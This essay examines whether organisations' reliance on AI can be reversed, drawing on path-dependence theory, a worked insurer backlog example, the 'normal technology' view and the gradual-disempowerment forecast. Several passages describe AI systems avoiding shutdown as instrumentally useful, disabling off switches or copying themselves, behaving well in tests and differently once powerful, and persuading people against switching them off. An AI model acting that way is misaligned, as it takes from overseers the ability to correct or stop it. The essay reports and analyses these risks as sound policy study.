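# The case that reliance on AI will remain reversible

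## What it means to be able to reverse reliance on AI

An organisation relies on artificial intelligence (AI) when it could not do some of its work, or would do it much worse, without an AI system. If that system proved dangerous, could the people who depend on it manage without it? When officials at the British Foreign Office invited Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, to talk about the technology, they asked him whether one could just unplug it. People could, because AI systems run on computers and people can cut the electricity to them, but researchers disagree about whether they would.

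Withdrawal here means ceasing to use an AI system for work it was doing, whether by choice, by order or because the system has become unavailable. Reliance is reversible if the people who decide can withdraw the system at a cost and within a time that they will accept. Whether a case meets this definition is open to dispute, because acceptable costs and times vary. A cost that a defence ministry can easily absorb may ruin a small firm, and a marketing department may tolerate a month without service that would be unacceptable in an emergency ward. Lock-in occurs when the system can still be switched off, but withdrawal has become so costly, or so hard to agree on, that it does not happen.

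Sourbut responded to talk of "us" unplugging an AI system by asking who "we" are. An insurer might hand its claims to an AI system, let most of its clerks go, and then learn that the system may be unsafe. Its directors can end the service immediately, but claims will keep arriving, policyholders will be waiting for money, and the clerks will have found other jobs. The directors have to weigh a certain loss of their own against an uncertain danger that may fall mostly on other people, while a rival that keeps its system running can take their customers. If a regulator decides instead, everybody who would lose by the shutdown still has a reason to argue against it, and arguing is easier when the danger is unclear.

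Safety researchers also argue that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, because a system will usually get further with its goal while running than while switched off. It may therefore select actions that keep it running, even if it has no fear of death. People often worry that such a system would disable its off switch or copy itself to another machine, but an indispensable system would need to do neither, because people would have their own reasons to leave it on. Dependence can also arise without the system acting to avoid shutdown, since companies that sell AI compete for market share and customers who cannot easily leave are worth more to them.

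### Four levels of reversal

People who talk about "switching off AI" may have any of four things in mind.

1. Use of one model. The organisation stops using one trained AI program and moves to another version from the same company.
2. Use of one supplier. It replaces one company's AI system with another's. Contracts, data connections and working habits change, but this is only a supplier switch: reliance on AI as such continues.
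3. Use of AI for one function. Claims go back to people or to ordinary software, or the organisation gives up handling them. If people are to take over, they need fallback capacity, which means the staff, skills, equipment and procedures that can do the work without AI.
4. Use of AI across an economy. Many organisations withdraw at once and compete for the same experienced people, while the firms they buy from and sell to are in the same trouble.

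Evidence that one kind of reversal is possible is not evidence that a broader kind is. A company that changes AI suppliers in a month shows that its contracts and software are flexible, but not that people could do the work. An office that brings its clerks back shows that people can still do its work. But it hired them while other employers were still using AI and did not need them, so its success does not show that many employers could do the same at once.

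The inference fails in the other direction too. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argued that light-water reactors came to dominate the market over designs that were thought superior largely because the US Navy had adopted and developed light water for submarines, which gave it a long head start by the time a civilian market appeared. A country locked in to this type of reactor might still be able to give up nuclear power, while a country with a free choice of reactors might be unable to do without the electricity.

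### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Sourbut answered the officials with six properties. The first is rapidity, meaning that a system may gain power or influence faster than people can react. The second is imperceptibility, meaning that people do not notice its growing power or harmful aims until too late. The third is robustness, which comes from the redundancy that software engineers deliberately build in so that shutting down some of the machines does not interrupt the service. The fourth is dependence, which arises when other things people value rely on the system and would suffer if it were removed, as with a bank that is "too big to fail". The fifth is defence, which includes weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection, and can deter people without being used. The sixth is expansionism, meaning growth or replication, which is easy for software because it can be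 copied.

A system need not have all six properties to obstruct a shutdown, since enough of any one might do so. Rapidity and imperceptibility affect whether people find out in time. Robustness, defence and expansionism affect whether an attempted shutdown would succeed. Dependence, the property at issue here, affects whether anyone is willing to attempt one.

It is also the one that ordinary, well-behaved software can acquire without anyone's hostile intent. Sourbut expected it to cause trouble sooner than the others, and thought that emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as economic need. He suggested either avoiding dependence on increasingly capable but unproven systems or planning for the damage that a shutdown would do.

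### How a choice becomes hard to undo

Economists use the term path dependence for the way early choices constrain later ones. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the Stanford economist Paul David (1985) applied it to sequences of economic change in which remote events, including chance ones, can strongly influence the outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer, rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had hardly more than 5,000 machines with his layout. Engineers soon found other ways to prevent jamming, but by the mid-1890s the industry was still settling on QWERTY. David gave three causes. First, keyboards and typists' training had to match. Second, each typist who learned the layout made it more attractive to employers, and each machine an employer bought made it more attractive to the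 next typist. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the mechanism with technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one. Knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win, and standard taxes or subsidies do not easily displace the winner. David illustrated this with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and draws again. If a colour's chance of being drawn rises steeply enough with its share of the urn, one colour's share approaches 100%, and the early draws have the most influence on which colour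 that is.

The most relevant detail for AI in David's article is about retraining. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which teaching typists the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Private employers had little incentive to follow, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. If the Navy's figures were right, a change can be cheap and still not happen. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have dismissed the QWERTY story as a myth, and David himself said that it did not establish how much of the world works this way. Railways are a less disputed example. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the concept, points out that a track gauge outlives any piece of equipment that uses it, because a railway is reluctant to convert unless its neighbours do too. The railway therefore has to get them to agree as well as pay for new track.

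This theory concerns rival technologies that do the same job, so it is a better guide to switching AI suppliers than to giving up AI entirely. It applies to giving up AI only if one treats human work as the rival technology, with its own training courses and experienced people, both of which become scarcer as fewer employers ask for them. That seems reasonable, but neither David nor Arthur tested it.

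David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem for governments in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people could change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time these harms were obvious, changes were hard to make. He called the cause entrenchment, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) explains as technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. He advised favouring "corrigible" decisions,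 in which people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. Large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure all make a technology less corrigible.

Societies have plainly controlled some technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, cites the past forty years of regulation of pollution, civil aviation and nuclear safety, which often arrived late and then caught up. It succeeded where the risks worked through familiar mechanisms, as with the exhaust from a new engine, or where competent organisations ran a fairly small number of facilities with safety built into their routines. According to the article, technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined are likely to be harder to control, and that description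 fits general-purpose AI well. Most of these successes are also limited as evidence that reliance can be reversed, because they made a technology, such as the car, cleaner or safer while people continued to use it.

### An illustration: the claims office

A small calculation shows why fallback capacity matters so much. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real office.

Let one "week of work" be the amount that arrives in a week, which is also what the original human staff could handle in a week. On the day the office withdraws its AI system, a share *s* of that human capacity is missing. Hiring then restores a share *r* of the original capacity each week. After *t* weeks the gap is *s* − *rt*, and it closes after *s*/*r* weeks. Unprocessed work piles up for as long as there is a gap, so the total is the area of a triangle with height *s* and length *s*/*r*:

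backlog = *s*²/(2*r*) weeks of work

Suppose an office receives 50,000 claims a week and used to have 100 clerks to handle them, but kept only 30 after bringing in AI. It now has to do without the system and can hire five clerks a week, so *s* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.05. The office needs 14 weeks to get back to full strength, and by then it has a backlog of 4.9 weeks of work, or 245,000 claims. Had it kept 90 clerks, it would have needed two weeks and ended up with a backlog of 5,000 claims. Keeping three times as many clerks cuts the missing share to a seventh and the backlog to a forty-ninth, because the formula squares the missing share. Doubling the hiring rate only halves the backlog.

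The backlog will still be there when the hundredth clerk starts work, because a full staff can only keep pace with new claims. If overtime adds a tenth to capacity, clearing 245,000 old claims takes another 49 weeks, while clearing 5,000 takes one week.

The formula assumes that AI did all the missing work, that hiring is steady, that new staff are fully skilled on their first day and that the flow of claims does not change. Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes the backlog worse. Every week of training before recruits become useful adds *s* weeks of work, which is 35,000 claims for the office that kept 30 clerks. If cheap processing had led the insurer to take on twice as many customers, 100 clerks would never catch up. If other insurers were withdrawing at the same time and hiring fell to two or three clerks a week, the backlog would roughly double, so one office's recovery is weak evidence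 of how an economy would recover. The insurer could reduce the backlog by paying small claims unread or by bringing in another company's AI, though the second option would continue its reliance on AI.

Keeping 90 clerks means paying 60 extra salaries every week for work that a machine could have done. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is generally expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that this undoes the advice, because how much to spend on flexibility depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, and by Collingridge's own account nobody can know that early on. Croy proposed, more modestly, that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. For the insurer, that might mean keeping one department in which people still do the work. This would preserve the skill, but with only 30 clerks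 who know the job, the insurer would still be 70 short of the number it needs.

Three arguments suggest that reliance on AI will stay reversible. The first is that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to correct mistakes. The second is that people control the power supply, chips and data centres that every AI system needs. The third is that societies have given up established technologies before, such as nuclear power. Proponents of the opposing forecast, gradual disempowerment, expect people to lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over their roles, until nobody can switch it off without unacceptable harm.

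## The argument that AI will spread slowly enough to correct

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor, and they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this will take neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They object to treating it as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent and escape human control. They call their view of AI's future the median outcome and do not give a probability for it.

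If they are right, people will have years to discover that some use of AI was a mistake. The essay does not directly address whether people could then withdraw the system.

### From a new method to changed work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use increases, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

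Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on limits to the invention of new AI methods. Such limits do exist. AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas, and for decades most of them neglected neural networks, which nearly all current systems use. The limits and cost of computing hardware have also slowed the development of methods. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use. A new record on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) therefore does little to refute their argument.

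Innovation is slow wherever errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle harder roads and so collect better data for further improvement. This took more than two decades because developers could not let cars crash as freely as AlphaZero lost games. In offices, much of what an AI system would need to know is not written down, and firms are wary of sharing what is, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each sector or even each company.

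Narayanan gave newer evidence on this point in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul. His team had tested AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, using models released over about two years. Narayanan (2026) reported in *What will be left for us to work on?* that accuracy rose steeply over that period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm could give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it almost useless for unsupervised work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

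For high-stakes uses, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a list of about 50 applications that they had earlier helped compile. In each, an organisation predicts what a person will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and uses the prediction to make a decision about them. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and none of the applications uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

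They attribute much of this lag to safety, since complex models are harder to check. Their example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was drawing on diagnoses doctors had already made. The failure gives hospitals a good reason to be cautious, but it is weaker evidence that they are cautious, because they were already using the tool when it failed.

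Outside such areas, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a now dated survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That averages 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. In the same study, personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, while generative AI reached 40% in two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive while chatbots were cheap or free, and that counting users ignores how much each one uses the product. They think adoption may even have been slower than for the computer, depending on the measure.

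Hours of use measure diffusion better than a count of users does, but they measure reliance poorly. A shop uses its card reader for only a few minutes of each hour, but it cannot trade without it if its customers carry no cash. An insurer could likewise depend on an AI system that its employees use for only 1% of their time, if they use it for a step that every payment requires.

The argument that AI will take decades to spread rests mostly on the history of electricity. Paul David, the economist who wrote about the QWERTY keyboard, also studied the electrification of factories. He found that the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. In Seoul, Narayanan explained why. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove machines across the building through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced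 only the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they supplied power wherever a machine needed it, laid out the factory around the production line, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

He expects AI to require a similar rebuilding of work, which he now calls adaptation and considers the last and slowest phase. He thinks it takes decades and had not really started by July 2026, even among software engineers, who adopted AI early.

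### Control without approving every action

Slow diffusion would help little if people lost control of each system as soon as they installed it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject two common proposals for keeping control. The first is to train the model well and rely on it to act safely. They think this can play only a limited part, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish, for example, a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one. The second is to have a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation. That person either ends up approving actions without reviewing them or loses business to a competitor with fewer checks.

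Between these extremes, they list methods that engineers already use on other systems. The insurer in the earlier example could apply most of them to its claims system.

- Auditors test the system before it goes into service and at intervals afterwards, for instance on old claims whose correct outcome the insurer knows.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system departs from its usual behaviour, such as by refusing twice as many claims as last week.
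- A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, which here might mean that it pays nothing and forwards every claim to a clerk.
- A circuit breaker stops operations at a preset threshold, such as a limit on the day's payments. Stock exchanges added such breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
- Under the rule of least privilege the system gets only the access that it needs, so it can read a policy but not change a customer's bank details.
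- Reversible actions leave time for correction, as when the bank holds each payment for a day before releasing it.

"Reversible" in this list applies to single actions. The insurer may be able to cancel any payment the system makes and still be unable to manage without the system. Fail-safes and circuit breakers stop the system, but somebody else then has to do its work. An insurer with 90 clerks can leave its breaker tripped for a month, but one with 30 will be under pressure to reset it that afternoon, whatever caused it to trip.

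Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines that do work once done by hand. Narayanan compared the future knowledge worker to a crane operator. This may well preserve control, but a crane operator does not keep the strength to lift the load, and an employee who only supervises an AI's claims decisions gets little practice at making them.

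Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies would pay to control AI because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor left Tesla's prospects open. Four companies are a small sample, though losing a licence is a believable cause of failure. The example also comes from an early stage of diffusion, when Cruise's passengers could still take a taxi or drive themselves, so a regulator could stop the service without stranding them.

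Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Companies raced to make their recommendation algorithms more compelling, the market did not correct them, and regulators were slow. They explain the difference mainly by how easily harm can be attributed, since people can trace a crash to a car, while researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. Excessive reliance on AI seems closer to social media. It does no visible damage while the system works, and when the system fails, people are likely to blame the failure rather than the earlier decision to let the clerks go.

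### Limits that the authors set

The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission for anyone asking whether AI can be withdrawn, since an armed force that gives up a useful system has to consider whether its enemies will do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that regulation could come too late if adoption were rapid enough. In April 2025 they knew of no consequential task in which adoption had been that rapid, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they named the adoption rate as a key figure to watch. They do not try to predict what would follow the world of advanced AI they envisage, and they compare doing so to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also allow that a single company might become so large that its failure would bring down much of society. Their example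 is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys the data on all of them. They see the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that case, and they want policy to prevent it.

By July 2026 Narayanan was prominently stating a further condition, that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously but does not think such a breakthrough would put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medicine would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

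### Why slow does not mean reversible

Electricity spread slowly and people largely kept control of it, yet no industrial country could now give it up. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly and be controllable. But anyone who uses their essay to argue that reliance on AI will stay reversible has to explain why countries could give up AI when they can't give up electricity.

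The history of factory electrification suggests that slow adoption might not keep reliance reversible. An owner who had only swapped a steam engine for an electric one could swap it back, but not after rebuilding the factory around movable power, which a steam engine could not supply. That rebuilding took decades, and it produced both the gains from electricity and the dependence on it. If AI follows this path, withdrawing it will be easy while it is only moderately useful and harder as firms adapt to it. Collingridge's dilemma, that people learn what is wrong with a technology only when it has become hard to change, would then apply in full.

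Slow adoption can even make it harder to return to working without AI, because people who learned the job unaided retire in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that careers last 40 years, that the people in an occupation are evenly spread by age, and that every recruit learns the job only with AI once adoption begins. After a two-year transition, 95% of those who learned to work unaided would still be of working age, compared with half after a twenty-year transition. Slow adoption also has an opposite effect, because firms that have not yet adopted AI keep training people to work without it. Which effect is stronger would depend on how unevenly AI spreads.

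Slow diffusion would keep reliance reversible only if problems appeared while few people depended on the system. Someone would also need the power and a reason to act on those problems, and enough fallback capacity would have to remain until they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, reasonably, that faults will show up early because organisations try a new system on unimportant work before they trust it with anything serious. They would never give a more responsible job to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible". These trials should catch crude faults, but they work less well against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves properly during tests and differently once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they consider it an engineering problem for developers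 to solve during development and use. Trials on minor tasks also would not reveal harms that come from reliance itself, such as the slow loss of a skill, because these harms develop only after many people have relied on the system for years.

Regulators could revoke Cruise's licence, but it is less clear who would intervene when companies use AI for ordinary management. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a fairly near future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and asks what is normal about that. Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", even if the AI did what its makers intended. He believes that people can prevent it, but he said that this would take policy and politics and would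 be hard. If so, continued human control depends on people winning that political fight as well as on how fast AI spreads.

The best evidence for Narayanan's side on fallback capacity comes from employment. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that the engineer understands well enough to answer for. AI reduces the work of writing code, which was perhaps a third of the total, while the other parts may be growing. He adds that radiologists have become more numerous since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. Translators have kept their jobs too, although AI came close to human quality in translation almost ten years ago. People who still have their jobs are available to take the work back, unlike the clerks the insurer let go, but they may no longer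 be able to do AI's part of it unaided.

Narayanan worries about a "dependence spiral" in his own work, in which he uses AI for tasks he has not mastered and so loses what little skill he had. His remedy is to learn the task first and use AI afterwards, and he spends about ten hours a week on new topics and ways of working. A professor can choose to do that, but a firm has only a weak incentive to pay for training that workers can take to another employer. The employers in David's keyboard story had the same weak incentive to retrain their typists.

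Narayanan, writing with Akash Kapur of the think tank New America, also provides the strongest evidence against an easy withdrawal. Firms that buy AI can now switch models cheaply, because several companies sell models of similar quality and routing software can send requests to any of them. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* (July 2026) that this makes it hard for AI companies to earn back the $4–8 trillion that investors are expected to put into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. The companies therefore have reason to sell products that customers cannot easily leave. A system that has accumulated a firm's documents, habits and procedures is harder to replace than a model, and long contracts or prepaid credits can make leaving too expensive.

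The extreme case is the "digital worker", an AI agent that belongs to a team and picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur cite Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer. They warn that without built-in portability it becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired", and they expect businesses to resist this product most for that reason.

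Narayanan and Kapur want competition authorities to consider common technical standards, portability rules and disclosure of switching costs before lock-in grows. These measures would make it easier to switch suppliers but would do little for a firm that wanted to stop using AI. They might even encourage firms to rely on AI more, since firms would no longer fear being tied to one supplier. Narayanan and Kapur describe only one mechanism that clearly makes it harder to stop using AI altogether, which is that users can lose the skill of working without it. They think this could have profound consequences for safety and for the resilience of the workforce. They also expect AI to become essential to most knowledge work in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that people could later give it up.

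### Two predictions and the results of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will seldom far outperform people who can use AI too. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation. They think that in many other fields chance limits what anyone can achieve, and that humans are already close to the limit. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both affect whether people can stop relying on AI, because an organisation gives up more when it switches off a system that is far better than its staff, and a very persuasive system might talk people out of switching it off.

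In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. This counts against the first prediction but does not fully test it. Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI with trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They also left some room in the prediction, because they were unsure how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration (being more or less confident than one's record justifies). The system beat the other entrants over one season, but it might not have beaten the best of them working together, and its lead might have been luck. Only the geopolitical questions are relevant to the prediction. Repeated wins over experienced teams on those questions would be hard to reconcile with it.

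The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The result meets the part of the prediction about trained human opponents, but does not clearly meet the part about self-interest. Donors lose money, but the essay had already discounted an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, on the ground that people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, raising donations differs from persuading someone to do something dangerous or ruinous.

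The prediction may therefore hold as worded, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. If professional persuaders were close to the limit of what is possible, no system should have done nearly three times as well. The condition about self-interest also gives little reassurance about reliance on AI. Most users of a useful service have some interest in keeping it, so someone arguing for keeping it does not have to persuade them to act against their interests.

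### The critics and the policy of resilience

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a long response published on Substack, says the essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true. Its writer shares that wish but calls for urgent work on governance and on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. A comforting conclusion can still be correct, so a critic has to identify a difference between AI and electricity that would change the outcome.

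In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson considered whether AI is normal. He largely sided with Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. He disagreed with them about danger. AI systems develop abilities that their developers did not foresee, including some useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thought this could justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

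Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that they had never applied the argument from slow diffusion to deliberate misuse. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may face criminals who adopted it much sooner. The risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society withstands the attacks that succeed.

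Kapoor and Narayanan's answer is resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working, and one discovery that made training cheap could defeat them. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to pay people who report software flaws, to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They say the internet became safer this way, though only after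 a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They admit that governments have not done enough to build resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the American federal government as hobbled by accumulated veto points. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where people on both sides agree. An argument that relies on slow diffusion to give institutions time is weaker if institutions do not use that time.

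Resilience could include the ability to manage without AI. The original essay quotes the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define a resilient system as one that keeps essentially the same function through a shock. Suddenly losing an AI system is such a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures ranging from a free press to early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, but they do not include keeping staff who can do the work unaided. Open-weight models, which they favour with some caution, would help an organisation whose supplier had cut it off, but it would still be using AI.

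Some of the measures would increase reliance on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt it because it finds software weaknesses that attackers would otherwise find first. That is sensible advice for a hospital's security team. But if attackers use AI as well, how hard it would be for the hospital to stop using AI depends on more than what its own staff can do. The hospital might go back to having people schedule appointments within a few months, but its network would need AI protection for as long as attackers used AI against it.

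## The forecast that AI use will become impossible to undo

A hospital that needs AI because its attackers have it is under the same pressure as a firm whose rivals use AI, or an army whose enemies do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of competition could lead people to lose influence over their own societies, with no way to recover it. In this account, AI improves bit by bit, and companies, governments and individuals adopt each improvement because they benefit from it. The loss of influence doesn't require an AI system to rebel or capabilities to jump suddenly.

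The argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people's labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people will be less able to steer them, and the results may drift away from what people want.
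4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can aggravate failures in the others.
6. If several drift at once, people will probably end up disempowered, which means unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the worst case they could not even keep themselves alive.

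### What institutions need people for

Kulveit and colleagues think that the need for human labour and thought matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and they can afford it because they get paid for their own work. If AI does the work instead, households earn less in wages, and firms have less reason to care what households want.

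In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The rising wages that Derek Thompson cited in May 2026 as a sign of normality therefore fit their forecast and the normal technology view equally well, and cannot yet be used to tell which is right.

Several pressures push firms towards AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than a rival that does not. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a person takes years to train. Employers must observe minimum wages and pay social contributions for staff, but face few such costs for software. Finally, people stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This last pressure matters most for reversibility because it can reduce the number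 of people to fall back on before AI can do the work. If students give up translation because of a forecast, there will be fewer translators even if the forecast is wrong.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing troops. They contrast these governments with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with AI would similarly lose little by ignoring voters, and its police force would contain fewer people who might refuse an order. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them.

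In culture, the argument is about which ideas survive. Customs and ideologies that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, because only people could pass them on. If AI systems write, select and increasingly consume much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading even as it ruins the people who hold it. Culture also creates reliance more directly, because once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, a person who refuses to use it loses company as well as convenience. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some parts of culture may eventually become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

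Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets can influence states just as well as states can regulate markets, although people usually expect such systems to restrain one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape public policy and public attitudes, and a company that had grown rich by replacing staff with AI could do the same. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects households from losing wages but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

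### Where the paper claims irreversibility

The abstract warns of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", although none of the six claims includes irreversibility. *Position*, the version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps that phrase. The executive summary calls the disempowerment "global and permanent". The conclusion says more cautiously that people may reach a position from which they cannot recover.

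Two arguments support the claim. Even the most brutal regimes of the past relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that ran on AI would not face that limit. People's means of correcting their institutions would also weaken as reliance on AI grew. A strike has little force when the employer can do without the strikers, and a state with enough surveillance could prevent a revolt.

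Kulveit and colleagues infer this from how institutions work, and they do not estimate when the point of no return would come. They say research is still needed on the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised", and they believe that people can still intervene. Their suggestions include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to evade it.

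The paper also does not explain why people with a working off switch would not use it. Four of its six authors mentored the unfinished research that GideonF (2025) summarizes in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, which tries to answer this question. GideonF assumes that engineers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked, and describes eight routes to permanent disempowerment. On some of these routes, people give up the switch. A legislature might grant AI systems a right not to be shut down, or owners might become attached to their systems or fear being tricked into using the switch at the wrong moment.

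Lock-in, as defined, could also happen in three ways while people can still switch the AI systems off. Shutdown may do too much damage, because no backup can do what the systems do. Organisations that shut their systems down may lose out to those that keep theirs running. Or the people able to shut the systems down may never act together. GideonF adds that automated organisations could exist for any length of time without the loss of influence being permanent, so long as people might still coordinate to shut them down. On this account, permanence depends largely on whether people can agree, which may be difficult.

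### Two insurers that would both rather stop

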